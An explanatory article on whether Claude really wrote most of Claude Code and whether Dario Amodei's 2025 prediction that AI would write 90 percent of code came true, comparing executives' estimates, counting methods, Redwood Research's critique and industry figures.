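# Anthropic's claims that Claude wrote most of Claude Code

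## What did Amodei predict, and what would count as AI writing 90 percent of code?

In May and June 2025, two senior people at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, said that Claude had written most of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Boris Cherny, who leads the tool's development, and Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, gave estimates ranging from 80 percent to 95 percent or more. The remarks drew attention because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of "the code" within three to six months, without specifying whose code he meant.

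Most of the later argument comes from that omission. Even if a high figure for Claude Code is accurate, it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, let alone how much of the world's code AI writes. Any such percentage also depends on which code is counted and who gets credit for lines that a person and a model both worked on.

### From a request to merged code

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a research preview, an early version meant partly to show the company how developers would use it. The tool ran in a terminal, a text window where programmers type commands. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send the results to GitHub, a website where many teams keep their software. Claude could change files itself, whereas programmers using earlier chatbots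 had to copy suggested code from a chat window and paste it into a file. Claude is the model that writes the code, and Claude Code is the program that supplies its tools.

When a programmer asks Claude to fix failing tests, it runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The programmer can interrupt Claude, type a correction or undo the edits. One setting makes Claude ask before each edit, and others let it edit without asking. A version of editing without asking existed by the spring of 2025, when Cherny and Cat Wu, the tool's product manager, discussed it in Latent Space's podcast interview *Claude Code*.

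So far the change exists only in the programmer's working copy. To share it, the programmer records it as a commit (a saved set of changes) on a branch (a separate line of work), then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Automated checks run on the proposal, colleagues comment on particular lines, and the programmer revises. When the required reviews and checks are complete, someone merges the change, and it becomes part of the code that colleagues use or that the company deploys. Claude can also handle much of the clerical work in this process. Anthropic's *Overview* of the tool mentions writing commit messages, creating branches and opening pull requests. Describing Anthropic's practice in 2025, Wu said that whoever merged the code had to answer for its quality, and Cherny said that a human still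 reviewed it.

A lot of code is never merged but can still be useful. Programmers write scripts to inspect a data file or try out an idea, run them once or twice, and throw them away. Wu told Latent Space that she had used Claude Code to analyse data and build charts, work that often produces such one-off code.

### The words of 10 March 2025

Amodei made the prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in a public conversation with its president, Michael Froman, titled *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Froman had asked about jobs, and whether AI would let people do far more than before or leave everyone on the sofa living on a universal basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two, said he had "a fair amount of concern", and turned to programming, where he said AI was advancing fastest.

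Amodei said Anthropic was finding that the world was not far from one "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and he gave a timeline: "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He then said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. The first statement is a forecast, softened only by "I think", while the second raises a possibility that a missed date alone would not disprove. Amodei attached no probability to either. He had mentioned 70 or 80 percent confidence earlier in the conversation, but for a much larger forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years.

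Counting from the day of the event, the window for the 90 percent prediction ran from 10 June 2025 (three months) to 10 September 2025 (six months). The twelve-month period ended on 10 March 2026. Cherny and Krieger spoke before the 90 percent window opened or near its start.

Amodei said programmers would still have to specify what an application was for, settle its overall design, work out how new code should fit with code others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as they kept these tasks, but he expected AI to take over the tasks too: "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems." Because programmers would still have these tasks at first, AI could write 90 percent of the code in September 2025 with every programmer still employed, so employment figures cannot be used to test the forecast.

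Press reports stated Amodei's prediction less carefully than he had. Three days after the event, Fore (2025), in the Fortune magazine article *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, described AI as writing 90 percent of "all the code produced", which is broader than anything Amodei had said. Entrepreneur, another business magazine, changed his "may" to "will" and reported that AI would write every line within a year, although it also quoted his original sentence. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, responded that AI might write 20 to 30 percent of the code. Fore also reported that AI already produced more than 25 percent of new code at Google. The Google figure covers one company's new code, while Krishna's appears to cover software in general, so they are hard to compare with each other or with Amodei's 90 percent.

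### What the 90 percent could refer to

Nothing in the transcript suggests that Amodei meant a single product. He more plausibly meant Anthropic's own code, since "what we are finding" sounds like a report from inside the company. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* about seven months after the prediction. It treats Anthropic's own code as the charitable reading, but allows that one could reasonably take Amodei to mean all professional software engineering. Amodei later defended the forecast by pointing to Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. But the original setting favours the wider reading, because Froman had asked about work across the economy, and an answer about one AI company's code would have been odd. The widest reading would also include every student exercise and hobby project, which nobody can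 count.

Even within one company, the share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. AI models write large amounts of code during training to solve practice problems, and no employee would have written that code otherwise. Including it would presumably make the AI share at a company like Anthropic very high, whatever its engineers did. Redwood Research excludes it and counts the kind of work that human employees do or might otherwise have done.

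It is harder to say whether one-off code should count. Redwood Research thinks that most people who talk about how much code an engineer has written mean merged code, and that counting throwaway scripts would raise the AI share by an amount that is hard to measure. Anthropic has since drawn the same distinction in a footnote to its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which separates the figure for lines merged to production from a higher estimate by the company's leaders that includes scripts and experimental code.

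The percentage also depends on the unit. The usual unit is lines of code, which gives a long-winded function more weight than a short one that does the same job. In the Latent Space interview, Cherny conceded that lines of code have drawbacks as a measure of productivity but thought it hard to find anything better. He mentioned the number of pull requests as another flawed option. By January 2026 he was using it, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as having shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, "each one 100% written by Claude". A pull request may contain one line or several thousand, so a share of pull requests cannot be converted into a share of lines.

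The prediction also depends on what "writing" means. Amodei leaves the aim and the design to the programmer and the writing to the AI, which suggests that "writing" meant producing the text of the code. That definition works well enough when the programmer accepts the text as it comes, but programmers often don't.

For example, a programmer might ask Claude for a button that exports a table. Claude proposes 60 lines, and the programmer rejects them and explains what is wrong. Claude then proposes 100 lines, which the programmer accepts. The programmer later deletes 20 of these, rewrites 30 so that little of the original wording remains, and types 20 new ones. The pull request now has 100 lines of code: 50 that Claude wrote and the programmer left unchanged, 30 that Claude drafted and the programmer rewrote, and 20 that the programmer wrote alone. It also includes 100 lines of a lock file,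 a list of software components that a program generates. Claude also wrote a 100-line script to test the button, and the programmer ran the script once and deleted it.

| What one counts | Credited to Claude | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines without the lock file; rewritten lines go to the programmer | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Merged lines without the lock file; rewritten lines go to Claude | 80 | 100 | 80% |
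| Merged lines with the lock file; rewritten lines go to the programmer | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Merged lines without the lock file, plus the test script; rewritten lines go to Claude | 180 | 200 | 90% |
| Pull requests with at least one line by Claude | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Pull requests that Claude wrote entirely | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Software companies use several of these rules in practice. Anthropic offers business customers a dashboard that measures what Claude Code contributes to their software. According to its instructions, the dashboard decides which lines count as Claude's by comparing the lines in a merged pull request with what Claude produced in recent sessions. It ignores lock files and other generated material, and it gives Claude no credit for code that a developer has changed by more than 20 percent. Applying this method line by line to the export button gives the 50 percent in the first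 row. The dashboard also reports the percentage of merged pull requests with at least one line from Claude Code, which is 100 in this example.

It also counts the lines that users accepted during their sessions. For the export button, that count would be at least 100. It would include the 20 lines that the programmer later deleted, because it ignores later deletions, but not the 60 rejected lines. In July 2025, inside the prediction window, Anthropic's *Analytics* page described a dashboard that counted accepted lines. Anthropic added the matching against merged code later, with the features it introduced in *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*. These measures are for customers and don't show how Anthropic's own staff arrived at their figures in 2025.

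Some teams rely on labels instead. Claude Code can add a line to a commit that names Claude as co-author, and anyone can then calculate the share of commits with that label. *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* is an engineer's account of doing this in a pilot with 30 to 40 colleagues. Some of them had worked entirely with Claude Code but made their commits by hand out of habit, which left no label, so the 65 percent was a minimum. Labels can also overstate Claude's share, because a commit can carry one even when a person wrote most of the lines.

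Leaving hand-written code out of the total can also raise AI's share. In *Cursor analytics not showing up*, a post on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, Reprovoid reported that two sets of hand-written changes were missing from the analytics. The reply was that Cursor deliberately filters out commits to which its AI contributed nothing. If the programmer with the export button then wrote another 100 lines by hand in a separate commit, Claude's share of the merged lines would fall from 50 percent to 25, but under Cursor's rule it would stay at 50.

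Averaging over thousands of changes does not remove these differences. If every pull request at a company has a few lines from Claude and people write the rest, 100 percent of pull requests contain AI code, but the share of lines written by AI may be close to zero.

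## What did Cherny and Krieger say, and how did they know?

Cherny and Krieger each gave an estimate in answer to a podcast host's question in May or June 2025, and neither mentioned a rule for counting code as written by Claude.

### Cherny's 80 to 90 percent

In the Latent Space interview of May 2025, Swyx, one of the hosts, said that the developer of Aider, a rival coding tool, always reported how much of Aider the tool had written. Swyx asked for the same number for Claude Code and suggested 50 or 80 percent. The answer was "Probably near 80 I'd say." The transcript attributes these words to Swyx, although they read like a guest's reply. Its speaker labels are wrong elsewhere too, and at one point Cherny appears to ask himself what Claude Code is. Either Cherny or Wu could have given the "near 80" answer.

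Cherny then called the share very high, and Wu added that people did a lot of code review. Cherny said Claude usually wrote the first version, and a person stepped in if it wasn't good. Some code had to be handwritten. He preferred to do intricate refactoring of data models (reorganising how a program structures its information) himself, because he had strong opinions about it and found it easier to experiment than to explain to Claude what he wanted. He said Claude's share "nets out to maybe like 80, 90%" of the code.

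"Nets out" suggests that Cherny was adding up impressions of which tasks went to Claude, and he didn't refer to any count. He also didn't say who got the credit when a person repaired Claude's draft. Tests may have raised the figure. Later in the interview, Cherny said that he had not written a unit test, a short program that checks one piece of code, by hand in many months, and Wu said that the team had a lot of them. Unit tests normally go into the shared codebase, so many AI-written tests can give a product a high AI share even if people wrote much of the code that its users run.

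### Krieger's 95 percent

Krieger gave a higher figure in the Lenny's Podcast interview *Anthropic's CPO on what comes next* (2025), which appeared on 5 June, five days before the prediction window opened. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked what percentage of Claude Code the tool had written itself. According to the transcript *Mike Krieger*, he answered that he "would be shocked if it wasn't 95% plus" and added that he would have to ask Cherny and the other technical leads. When Rachitsky repeated the 95 percent, Krieger said "That's my guess" and promised to come back with the real number.

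As chief product officer, Krieger was further from the code than Cherny, whose highest estimate a few weeks earlier had been 90 percent. Krieger supported his own guess by describing how the team worked and how colleagues elsewhere in the company contributed changes. Anthropic had just released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, which might explain part of the gap between the two estimates, but Krieger didn't offer that explanation.

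The interview is also a source of the claim that AI was writing 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, a figure Rachitsky gave. He said that people at the company had shared numbers from 70 to 90 percent, credited the 90 to an engineering lead he didn't name, and based his next question on it. Krieger neither disputed the number nor repeated it. He said that Claude Code had generated over half of the pull requests across Anthropic, and "probably over 70%" by then. He didn't say whether that included pull requests partly written by a person.

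Krieger did have indirect evidence of a change. Anthropic was getting so many pull requests that it had to redesign its merge queue, the system that lines up accepted changes before they go into production. This is good evidence that there was more code, but it doesn't show how much of it was written by Claude and how much by the engineers.

On the episode's web page, Lenny's Podcast left out Krieger's hedges. It listed as a takeaway that "90% of Claude's code is now written by AI", which could refer to Claude Code or to everything Anthropic builds around Claude. It also promised to explain how Anthropic uses AI to write 90 to 95 percent of the code "for some products", but Krieger had given such a number for only one product, and he had called it a guess.

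### The figures after the summer of 2025

By October 2025 Anthropic as a company was claiming that 90 percent of Claude Code's codebase "was written using Claude Code itself", according to Maginative's trade-press report *Anthropic Launches Claude Code on the Web*. "Using" is looser than "by", since a programmer can use the tool and still write some of the lines.

Cherny's claims about his own work were more precise. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted on 27 December, he reported 259 pull requests and 497 commits in thirty days, with 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed. He said Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had written every line. He was in a good position to know, because the work was recent and his own. He was also removing code almost as fast as he added it. When code is replaced that quickly, Claude's share of the whole codebase soon approaches its share of newly written code. The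 speakers rarely said which share they meant.

A month later, Cherny and an Anthropic spokesperson gave different figures for the company as a whole. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026), published on 29 January 2026, reported Cherny's statement that "pretty much 100%" of code across Anthropic was AI-generated. In the same article, the spokesperson put the company's share at 70 to 90 percent, and the figure for Claude Code was about 90 percent.

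The official figure for Claude Code was lower than Krieger's guess from nearly eight months earlier, when Anthropic's models were weaker. Engineers are unlikely to have gone back to writing more of the tool by hand, so either Krieger guessed too high or the two figures were counted differently. Nolan doesn't say how the official numbers were calculated, and the 90 percent may have been October's figure repeated. It still deserves more weight than Krieger's guess, because a spokesperson has more reason to check a number than an executive talking on a podcast, and because it was less flattering than what Cherny was saying.

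On 3 February Krieger, by then head of Anthropic's Labs group, told a Cisco conference that for most of the company's products it was "effectively 100% just Claude writing". According to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*, he recalled that people had thought Amodei's prediction was crazy. In March Cherny gave a lower company-wide figure than he had in January, saying in The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast interview *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026) that Claude Code wrote "something like 80%" of Anthropic's code on average. That figure is within the spokesperson's range.

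In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from late spring 2026, Cherny said that Claude Code itself had been "100% written by Claude Code for over six months". That period includes January, when the official figure was about 90%. He repeated the 100% figure in June at a conference covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*. But WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026), a sponsor's summary of his interview with the podcast Acquired, puts the share of the team's code written by Claude Code at "over 90%". Cherny may have been rounding up, or applying a figure that was true of his own work to the whole team.

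| Period described | Cherny's own code | Claude Code | Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | About 20% (Cherny, recalled in 2026) | | |
| May 2025 | About 30% (Cherny, recalled in 2026) | 80–90% (Cherny) | |
| June 2025 | | 95% or more (Krieger's guess) | Probably over 70% of pull requests (Krieger) |
| October 2025 | | 90% (Anthropic) | |
| January 2026 | 100% (Cherny) | About 90% (official); 100% (Cherny, recalled that spring) | 70–90% (spokesperson); "pretty much 100%" (Cherny) |
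| February 2026 | 100% (Cherny) | | "Effectively 100%" for most products (Krieger) |
| March 2026 | 100% (Cherny) | | About 80% (Cherny) |
| June 2026 | 100% (Cherny) | Over 90% (sponsor's summary); 100% (Cherny) | |

### Can the May 2025 figures both be right?

The recollections in the table's first two rows come from *Head of Claude Code*, a February 2026 interview on Lenny's Podcast. In the transcript on the site Versolexis, Cherny says Claude Code wrote maybe 20 percent of his code when Anthropic released it in February 2025, and maybe 30 percent in May. He was still using Cursor for most of his code then, and Claude Code's share didn't reach 100 percent until November. But also in May 2025, he told Latent Space that Claude had written 80 or 90 percent of the product.

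The low figure for the early months is believable. According to WorkOS's summary, Claude Code wrote 10 to 20 percent of Cherny's code "early on", after the project began in late 2024. Wu, speaking to Willison in July 2026, recalled that users of the first release had to monitor the tool closely. The figure for May is harder to believe.

The two May figures cover different things, Cherny's code and the whole team's, so both can be true, but only if Cherny wrote a small part of the product and his colleagues wrote very little by hand. If he wrote a tenth of the lines, an equal share in a team of ten, and Claude Code wrote 30 percent of those, it would have had to write about 86 percent of everyone else's code for the product as a whole to reach 80 percent, and about 97 percent for it to reach 90. If he wrote three-tenths of the lines, with Claude Code still writing 30 percent of those, the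 total could not exceed 79 percent, even if Claude Code wrote all of his colleagues' code.

Cherny probably contributed more than a tenth of the code. He started the project alone, the team didn't reach around ten engineers until July, and in the February 2026 interview he described himself as one of the most productive engineers at Anthropic. Any of his early code that survived in May would have further lowered Claude's share of the product's code, since Claude Code had written so little of it.

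Cherny's figures could both be right if his 80 or 90 percent covered everything Claude had written in either Cursor or Claude Code, while his later 30 percent covered Claude Code alone. Cursor is a separate product, but it could run Anthropic's models, and Lenny's Podcast credits Claude 3.5 with its take-off. But Swyx had asked about Claude Code specifically, and Cherny has not publicly reconciled the numbers this way. Cherny may also have misremembered, since he was looking back nine months and telling a story of rapid growth. The 2025 estimate was at least made at the time, but if his recollection is even roughly correct and both figures refer to Claude Code, 90 percent is hard to believe for May and 80 percent is doubtful.

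### Why Claude Code was a favourable case

Whatever the exact share was, Claude had unusually good conditions for writing Claude Code. *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) reports that the engineers chose TypeScript, a language common in web development, and React, a library for building user interfaces, partly because the model was already very capable with both. Most teams inherit a codebase that wasn't chosen to suit the model.

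Krieger told Rachitsky that most of Anthropic's other code is in Python, with some Go and Rust. Python is also a common language, so TypeScript alone can't set Claude Code apart. The product's simplicity probably matters more. Orosz describes it as a lightweight shell around the model, which does almost all the work, and reports that the team tries to write as little business logic as possible. Cherny has qualified his own claims in the same way, telling Platformer that the kind of coding he does, on "pretty simple codebases", was solved, but that Claude still made mistakes in the large, complicated codebases of customers such as NASA.

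The engineers building Claude Code were best placed to improve it because they used it for their own programming. When it got in their way, they could change it and try the new version within hours. In September 2025 there were about a dozen of them, putting out 60 to 100 internal releases a day, which everyone at Anthropic used. Other colleagues contributed changes too. Krieger described someone at Anthropic who knew no TypeScript, was annoyed by a problem in Claude Code, talked it through with Claude and submitted a fix within an hour. Contributions like that raise the share of code written by AI, because the contributor could hardly have written them by hand.

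Latent Space reports that Anthropic employees used Claude Code for free, while active customers spent about $6 a day. Some heavy users at the company ran up thousands of dollars' worth of usage. Anthropic's engineers therefore didn't have to make small edits by hand to save money, as an outside programmer might. Cherny said in February 2026 that his team deliberately understaffed projects, sometimes assigning a single engineer, because this forced people to hand more of the work to Claude.

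Changes in code review probably raised the share too, since an engineer who reads every line will rewrite some of them. Krieger said that the team at first reviewed pull requests line by line, as other teams did, but then found that Claude was generally right and that its pull requests were larger than most people could review. The engineers began having a second Claude read the code, while a person did something closer to acceptance testing, checking that the finished feature did what it should. A few weeks earlier, Wu had described "a lot of human code review", which may have meant the older practice or included this kind of testing.

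The team also became less strict about style. Cherny had banned classes, a common way of organising code, from the Claude Code codebase, and on Mondays he would undo the ones engineers had added over the weekend. According to WorkOS, Claude then started writing classes too, and he concluded that the results were fine and that his rule had been only an opinion. When a team drops rules like this, its engineers have fewer reasons to change what Claude wrote.

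Krieger told Rachitsky that this way of working had gone well as of June 2025, but that he could imagine it "going off the rails" and leaving the team with a codebase that nobody could maintain. A year later, people still approved the changes after a group of Claudes had reviewed them, but Cherny listed maintainability among the bottlenecks that had appeared once writing and reviewing code became fast. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic responded by having Claude run automated routines that keep improving the codebase.

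## Did the claims show that the prediction had come true?

Claude Code is one product, and Amodei's prediction was about "the code". The claims about Claude Code are evidence for the prediction only if Claude wrote about as large a share of Anthropic's other code, and if programmers elsewhere relied on AI about as heavily as Anthropic's did. Both assumptions are doubtful. If Claude Code made up a twentieth of the code that Anthropic merged, Krieger's 95 percent would account for less than five percentage points of the company-wide share, and the rest would depend on teams that neither Krieger nor Cherny had described in any detail.

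### What Amodei claimed for the company

Amodei made the company-wide claim himself in September 2025, as the six months were ending, when he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code written at Anthropic. He added that people had thought his prediction was falsified because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. That corrects a misreading of the prediction as being about jobs, but the low end of his range still falls short of the predicted 90 percent. At 70 percent, people write 30 percent of the code, three times the share he predicted. Redwood Research, which quotes the remark, suspects that Amodei had only a vague sense of the number.

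*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), a paper on the economics of freely shared software, cites the remark as evidence of how far AI coding had spread, alongside Google's figure of more than a quarter. Google specified that it was counting new code that engineers had reviewed and accepted, but Amodei gave no such definition for his range.

In October 2025 Amodei went further in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce. He said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant that the model was writing 90 percent of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was on many teams, but "not uniformly".

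The reply takes back much of the claim. If half of a company's code comes from teams where Claude writes 90 percent and the other half from teams where it writes 60 percent, Claude writes 75 percent of the company's code. The company-wide figure can reach 90 percent only if teams above 90 make up for those below. But the stronger version is the one that spread. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* left the qualification out of its headline, and its opening sentence changed Amodei's "many teams" to "most teams".

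### Greenblatt's estimate

In a Redwood Research post later that month, Ryan Greenblatt concluded that the company-wide claim was false. He estimated that AI was writing about 50 percent of the lines merged across Anthropic. He accepted that some teams were at around 90 percent, but thought they were a minority. He didn't name those teams, though the one building Claude Code would be an obvious candidate, and his argument is compatible with Cherny's figure for that product. For example, if teams at 90 percent produced 30 percent of Anthropic's merged code and Claude wrote about a third of the rest, the company-wide share would be about 50 percent.

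Greenblatt also thought that AI's share would be much higher, "probably closer to 90% than 50%", if one counted all code that was of any use, including scripts that someone runs once. Suppose that Anthropic merges 10,000 lines and AI writes half of them. For AI's share to reach 90 percent, the 5,000 lines written by people would have to be a tenth of a 50,000-line total, so AI would also have to write 40,000 one-off lines. If people write even a few of the one-off lines, the number needed rises quickly.

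| AI share of all code, merged and one-off | One-off lines needed if AI writes all of them | One-off lines needed if people write 5% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 6,700 | 8,000 |
| 80% | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| 90% | 40,000 | 80,000 |

If people write a tenth of the one-off lines, no amount of them brings the total to 90 percent.

Amodei's September range and Greenblatt's 50 percent could therefore both be accurate if Amodei was counting one-off code. The low end would require only two throwaway lines for every three merged lines. The high end would require four for every merged line, which is a lot, but not absurd at a company whose researchers spend much of their time on experiments and data analysis. Amodei never said he was counting this way.

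Greenblatt's figure wasn't a measurement either. He drew on Amodei's public remarks, private conversations with Anthropic staff, and an Anthropic employee's claim at a conference called The Curve that AI wrote 90 percent of the company's code. He came to regard that claim as plainly false. He didn't name the staff he had spoken to or explain how they knew. Readers can't check the 50 percent, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the true number and judge Amodei's wrong by it. Its advantage is that Greenblatt said what he was counting. He also pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing fast. Greenblatt had a smaller stake, since he had predicted that it wouldn't happen.

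Greenblatt then asked how large the error was. Amodei had given no probability, so Greenblatt supplied one, taking "three to six months" to mean a 50 percent chance by about four and a half months and a 65 percent chance by six. On that reading, Amodei should have seen a 35 percent chance of missing the deadline. Greenblatt reckoned that his own expectations would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning that he would have given the miss slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did, or somewhat over 70 percent. That is a modest win, and one such miss is weak evidence that someone forecasts badly. Greenblatt was more worried that Amodei hadn't admitted the miss.

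He himself forecast that AI's share of Anthropic's merged code would reach 90 percent 9 to 15 months after the prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic reported more than 80 percent for May 2026. He also asked the company for an official number and an explanation of what it included and how Anthropic had measured it. He suggested putting it in a system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, because he trusted precise claims there more than remarks made on stage.

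### Whose code did the prediction cover?

Critics objected that Greenblatt was too generous in judging the prediction by Anthropic's code alone. Amodei's defence in October suggests that he meant more than that. If the prediction had concerned only Anthropic's code, he would have had no reason to mention the companies that Anthropic works with. Saying that a prediction is true "within" some places also implies that it covered more than those places. Even the phrase that favours the narrow reading, "what we are finding", can mean "what we are learning". For example, a company can find that AI will soon write most advertising copy even if the company writes none.

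The widest reading has a different weakness. A count of all the code in the world isn't very useful, because anyone can have a short script print a million lines overnight, and those lines would count as much as the software that runs a bank. People who make this point prefer to count code merged at large technology companies, or economically useful code. Either measure would fit Froman's question about jobs.

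It is also unclear whether Anthropic is the most favourable place to look. A business that builds routine websites, with forms and database pages that vary little between customers, might be able to leave more of its code to AI than a company developing new kinds of models. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff had free access to the company's own tool and good reason to use it. Figures from Amodei's client companies might have settled the question, but he didn't give any or name the companies.

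### The share of AI-written code elsewhere

Nobody had measured AI's share of all code when the prediction window closed. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, October 2026) still described the industry-wide share as unmeasured. The available evidence consists of company statements, surveys, and one large study of open-source code.

In that study, *Who is using AI to code?*, published in the journal Science, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) collected more than 30 million commits to GitHub projects in the programming language Python, made by about 160,000 programmers in six countries. To tell AI-written code from human code, they trained a classifier on examples of both. The human examples were mostly functions (self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before capable AI models existed. For the AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and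 a second model write a new function from the description. In tests on code it hadn't seen, the classifier scored 0.96 on a standard measure. This means that, given one AI-written function and one human function, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96 percent of the time.

Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions by American programmers at the end of 2024. The figure was 23 or 24 percent in Germany and France, 20 percent in India, and lower in China and Russia. Their data end about ten weeks before Amodei spoke, so they can't show whether his prediction came true, but they give a starting point. For this kind of code to reach 90 percent by 10 September 2025, the American share would have had to triple in little more than eight months. Professional code in other languages may have differed, although Daniotti and colleagues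 note that their estimate is close to what Microsoft and Amazon had claimed for their own code.

The company figures from 2025 are rougher. *20% to 30% of Our Code Was Written by AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 29 April Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, put the share at "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories. Much of that code is many years old, so Nadella probably meant newer code. At Google, the share of new code was around 30 percent in 2025, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026), and 50 percent by the autumn, according to *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026). Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, asked 1,149 people who wrote code or managed programmers about their work in 2025. On average they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted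 42 percent of the code they contributed. The share that AI wrote outright was presumably lower, because that figure includes code it only assisted with.

In the first week of September 2025, days before the six months were up, the technology news site The Information published *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Its reporters asked Claude whether the prediction had come true, and Claude gave it an F. Claude cited industry surveys and estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence. The reporters also spoke to Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI. He wouldn't have been surprised if AI had written or first drafted 90 percent of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see, but he thought the share was much lower for the backend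 code that runs behind it. Claude Code is a fairly thin program around a model, so it has little of what Sonwalkar called backend.

These figures are all imprecise, but the highest for a whole company in the autumn of 2025 is Google's 50 percent. They would all have to be badly wrong for AI to have been writing 90 percent of professional code by September.

By the spring of 2026 the numbers were much higher. In April, Google reported that 75 percent of its new code was AI-generated. *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated*, an article on the trade site DevOps.com, says that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had reported 65 percent. It also says that Meta's target for 2026 was for 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of the code they commit. This is a weaker standard than Google's figure, though Semafor calls the two similar. If all engineers commit equal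 amounts, Meta could meet the target with AI involved in about half of its code.

Spotify's figure is for pull requests rather than lines of code. In an interview with Cherny that Anthropic published as *Office Hours*, Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, said that 73 percent of pull requests were AI-authored. Spotify has 2,900 engineers and a backend of more than 20 million lines, so it is a harder test of the prediction than Claude Code. But it also uses an AI agent to make the same routine update across thousands of software components, which it used to do with conventional scripts. Gustavsson didn't say whether the 73 percent includes those updates. If it does, many small, nearly identical changes could raise AI's share of pull requests without similarly raising its share of lines.

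Surveys of programmers still gave lower numbers. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey by the programming tools company JetBrains put the AI-generated share of new code at 47 percent, even though 90 percent of programmers used AI agents every week.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) offers a reason why the worldwide share could be far higher than that. On 13 March 2026, a year after the prediction, the technology blogger John Gruber wrote that AI might well be generating 90 percent of all lines or more, mostly in apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. If people write as many lines as they did a year earlier and AI adds ten times as many, its share is 91 percent, even though it hasn't replaced any human work. A survey of programmers would miss much of this code if non-programmers are generating it. Gruber had no data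 and was writing six months after the deadline, but his argument shows how the prediction could come true on the widest reading without changing much for programmers. Greenblatt's rule for Anthropic would also count such additional code, as long as it was the kind of thing an employee might have written.

### Later verdicts on the prediction

In a February 2026 podcast interview (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Amodei recalled predicting that AI would write 90 percent of "the lines of code", a unit he hadn't mentioned in March 2025. He said this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and among many people who used its models. He also called it "a very weak criterion", because a model can write 90 percent of the lines while the company still needs all of its engineers.

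He was right about the engineers, but "at some places" is a much easier test than the one he had set. Some small teams may already have met it when he made the prediction.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts about that year, judged Amodei's prediction "False in the relevant sense" and gave the number of lines of code as an example of an irrelevant metric. That reason is weak, because Amodei has said he meant lines. The figures from Microsoft and Google are better grounds for the same verdict.

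Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, also called the prediction "clearly wrong", though less wrong than the views of people who had expected little from AI coding. He thought much of the error came from Amodei overestimating how quickly people would adopt the tools. This fits the companies outside Anthropic, where the share of code written by AI kept climbing well after the deadline, but it doesn't explain a shortfall at Anthropic, which built the tool. If Greenblatt's 50 percent was roughly right, the models of 2025 probably weren't yet good enough to write most of the rest.

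## What did Anthropic's later measurements show?

In June 2026 Anthropic published a company-wide figure and explained what it had counted, which neither Amodei nor Cherny had done. Its essay *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025.

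Unlike the leaders' estimate of 90 percent or more, this figure leaves out scripts and experimental code and counts only merged lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude. In the essay's third footnote, the company called the figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code, which nobody typed by hand either.

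Together, these two problems could make Claude's share look much smaller than it is. Suppose Anthropic merges 1,000 lines and credits Claude with 820. Of the other 180, a program generated 60, and Claude wrote 20 that the system missed. Excluding the generated lines, Claude wrote 840 of 940, or 89 percent. The leaders' estimate would then be about right for merged code alone, without counting scripts. But Anthropic didn't give the size of either group or explain who gets credit when a programmer rewrites Claude's draft.

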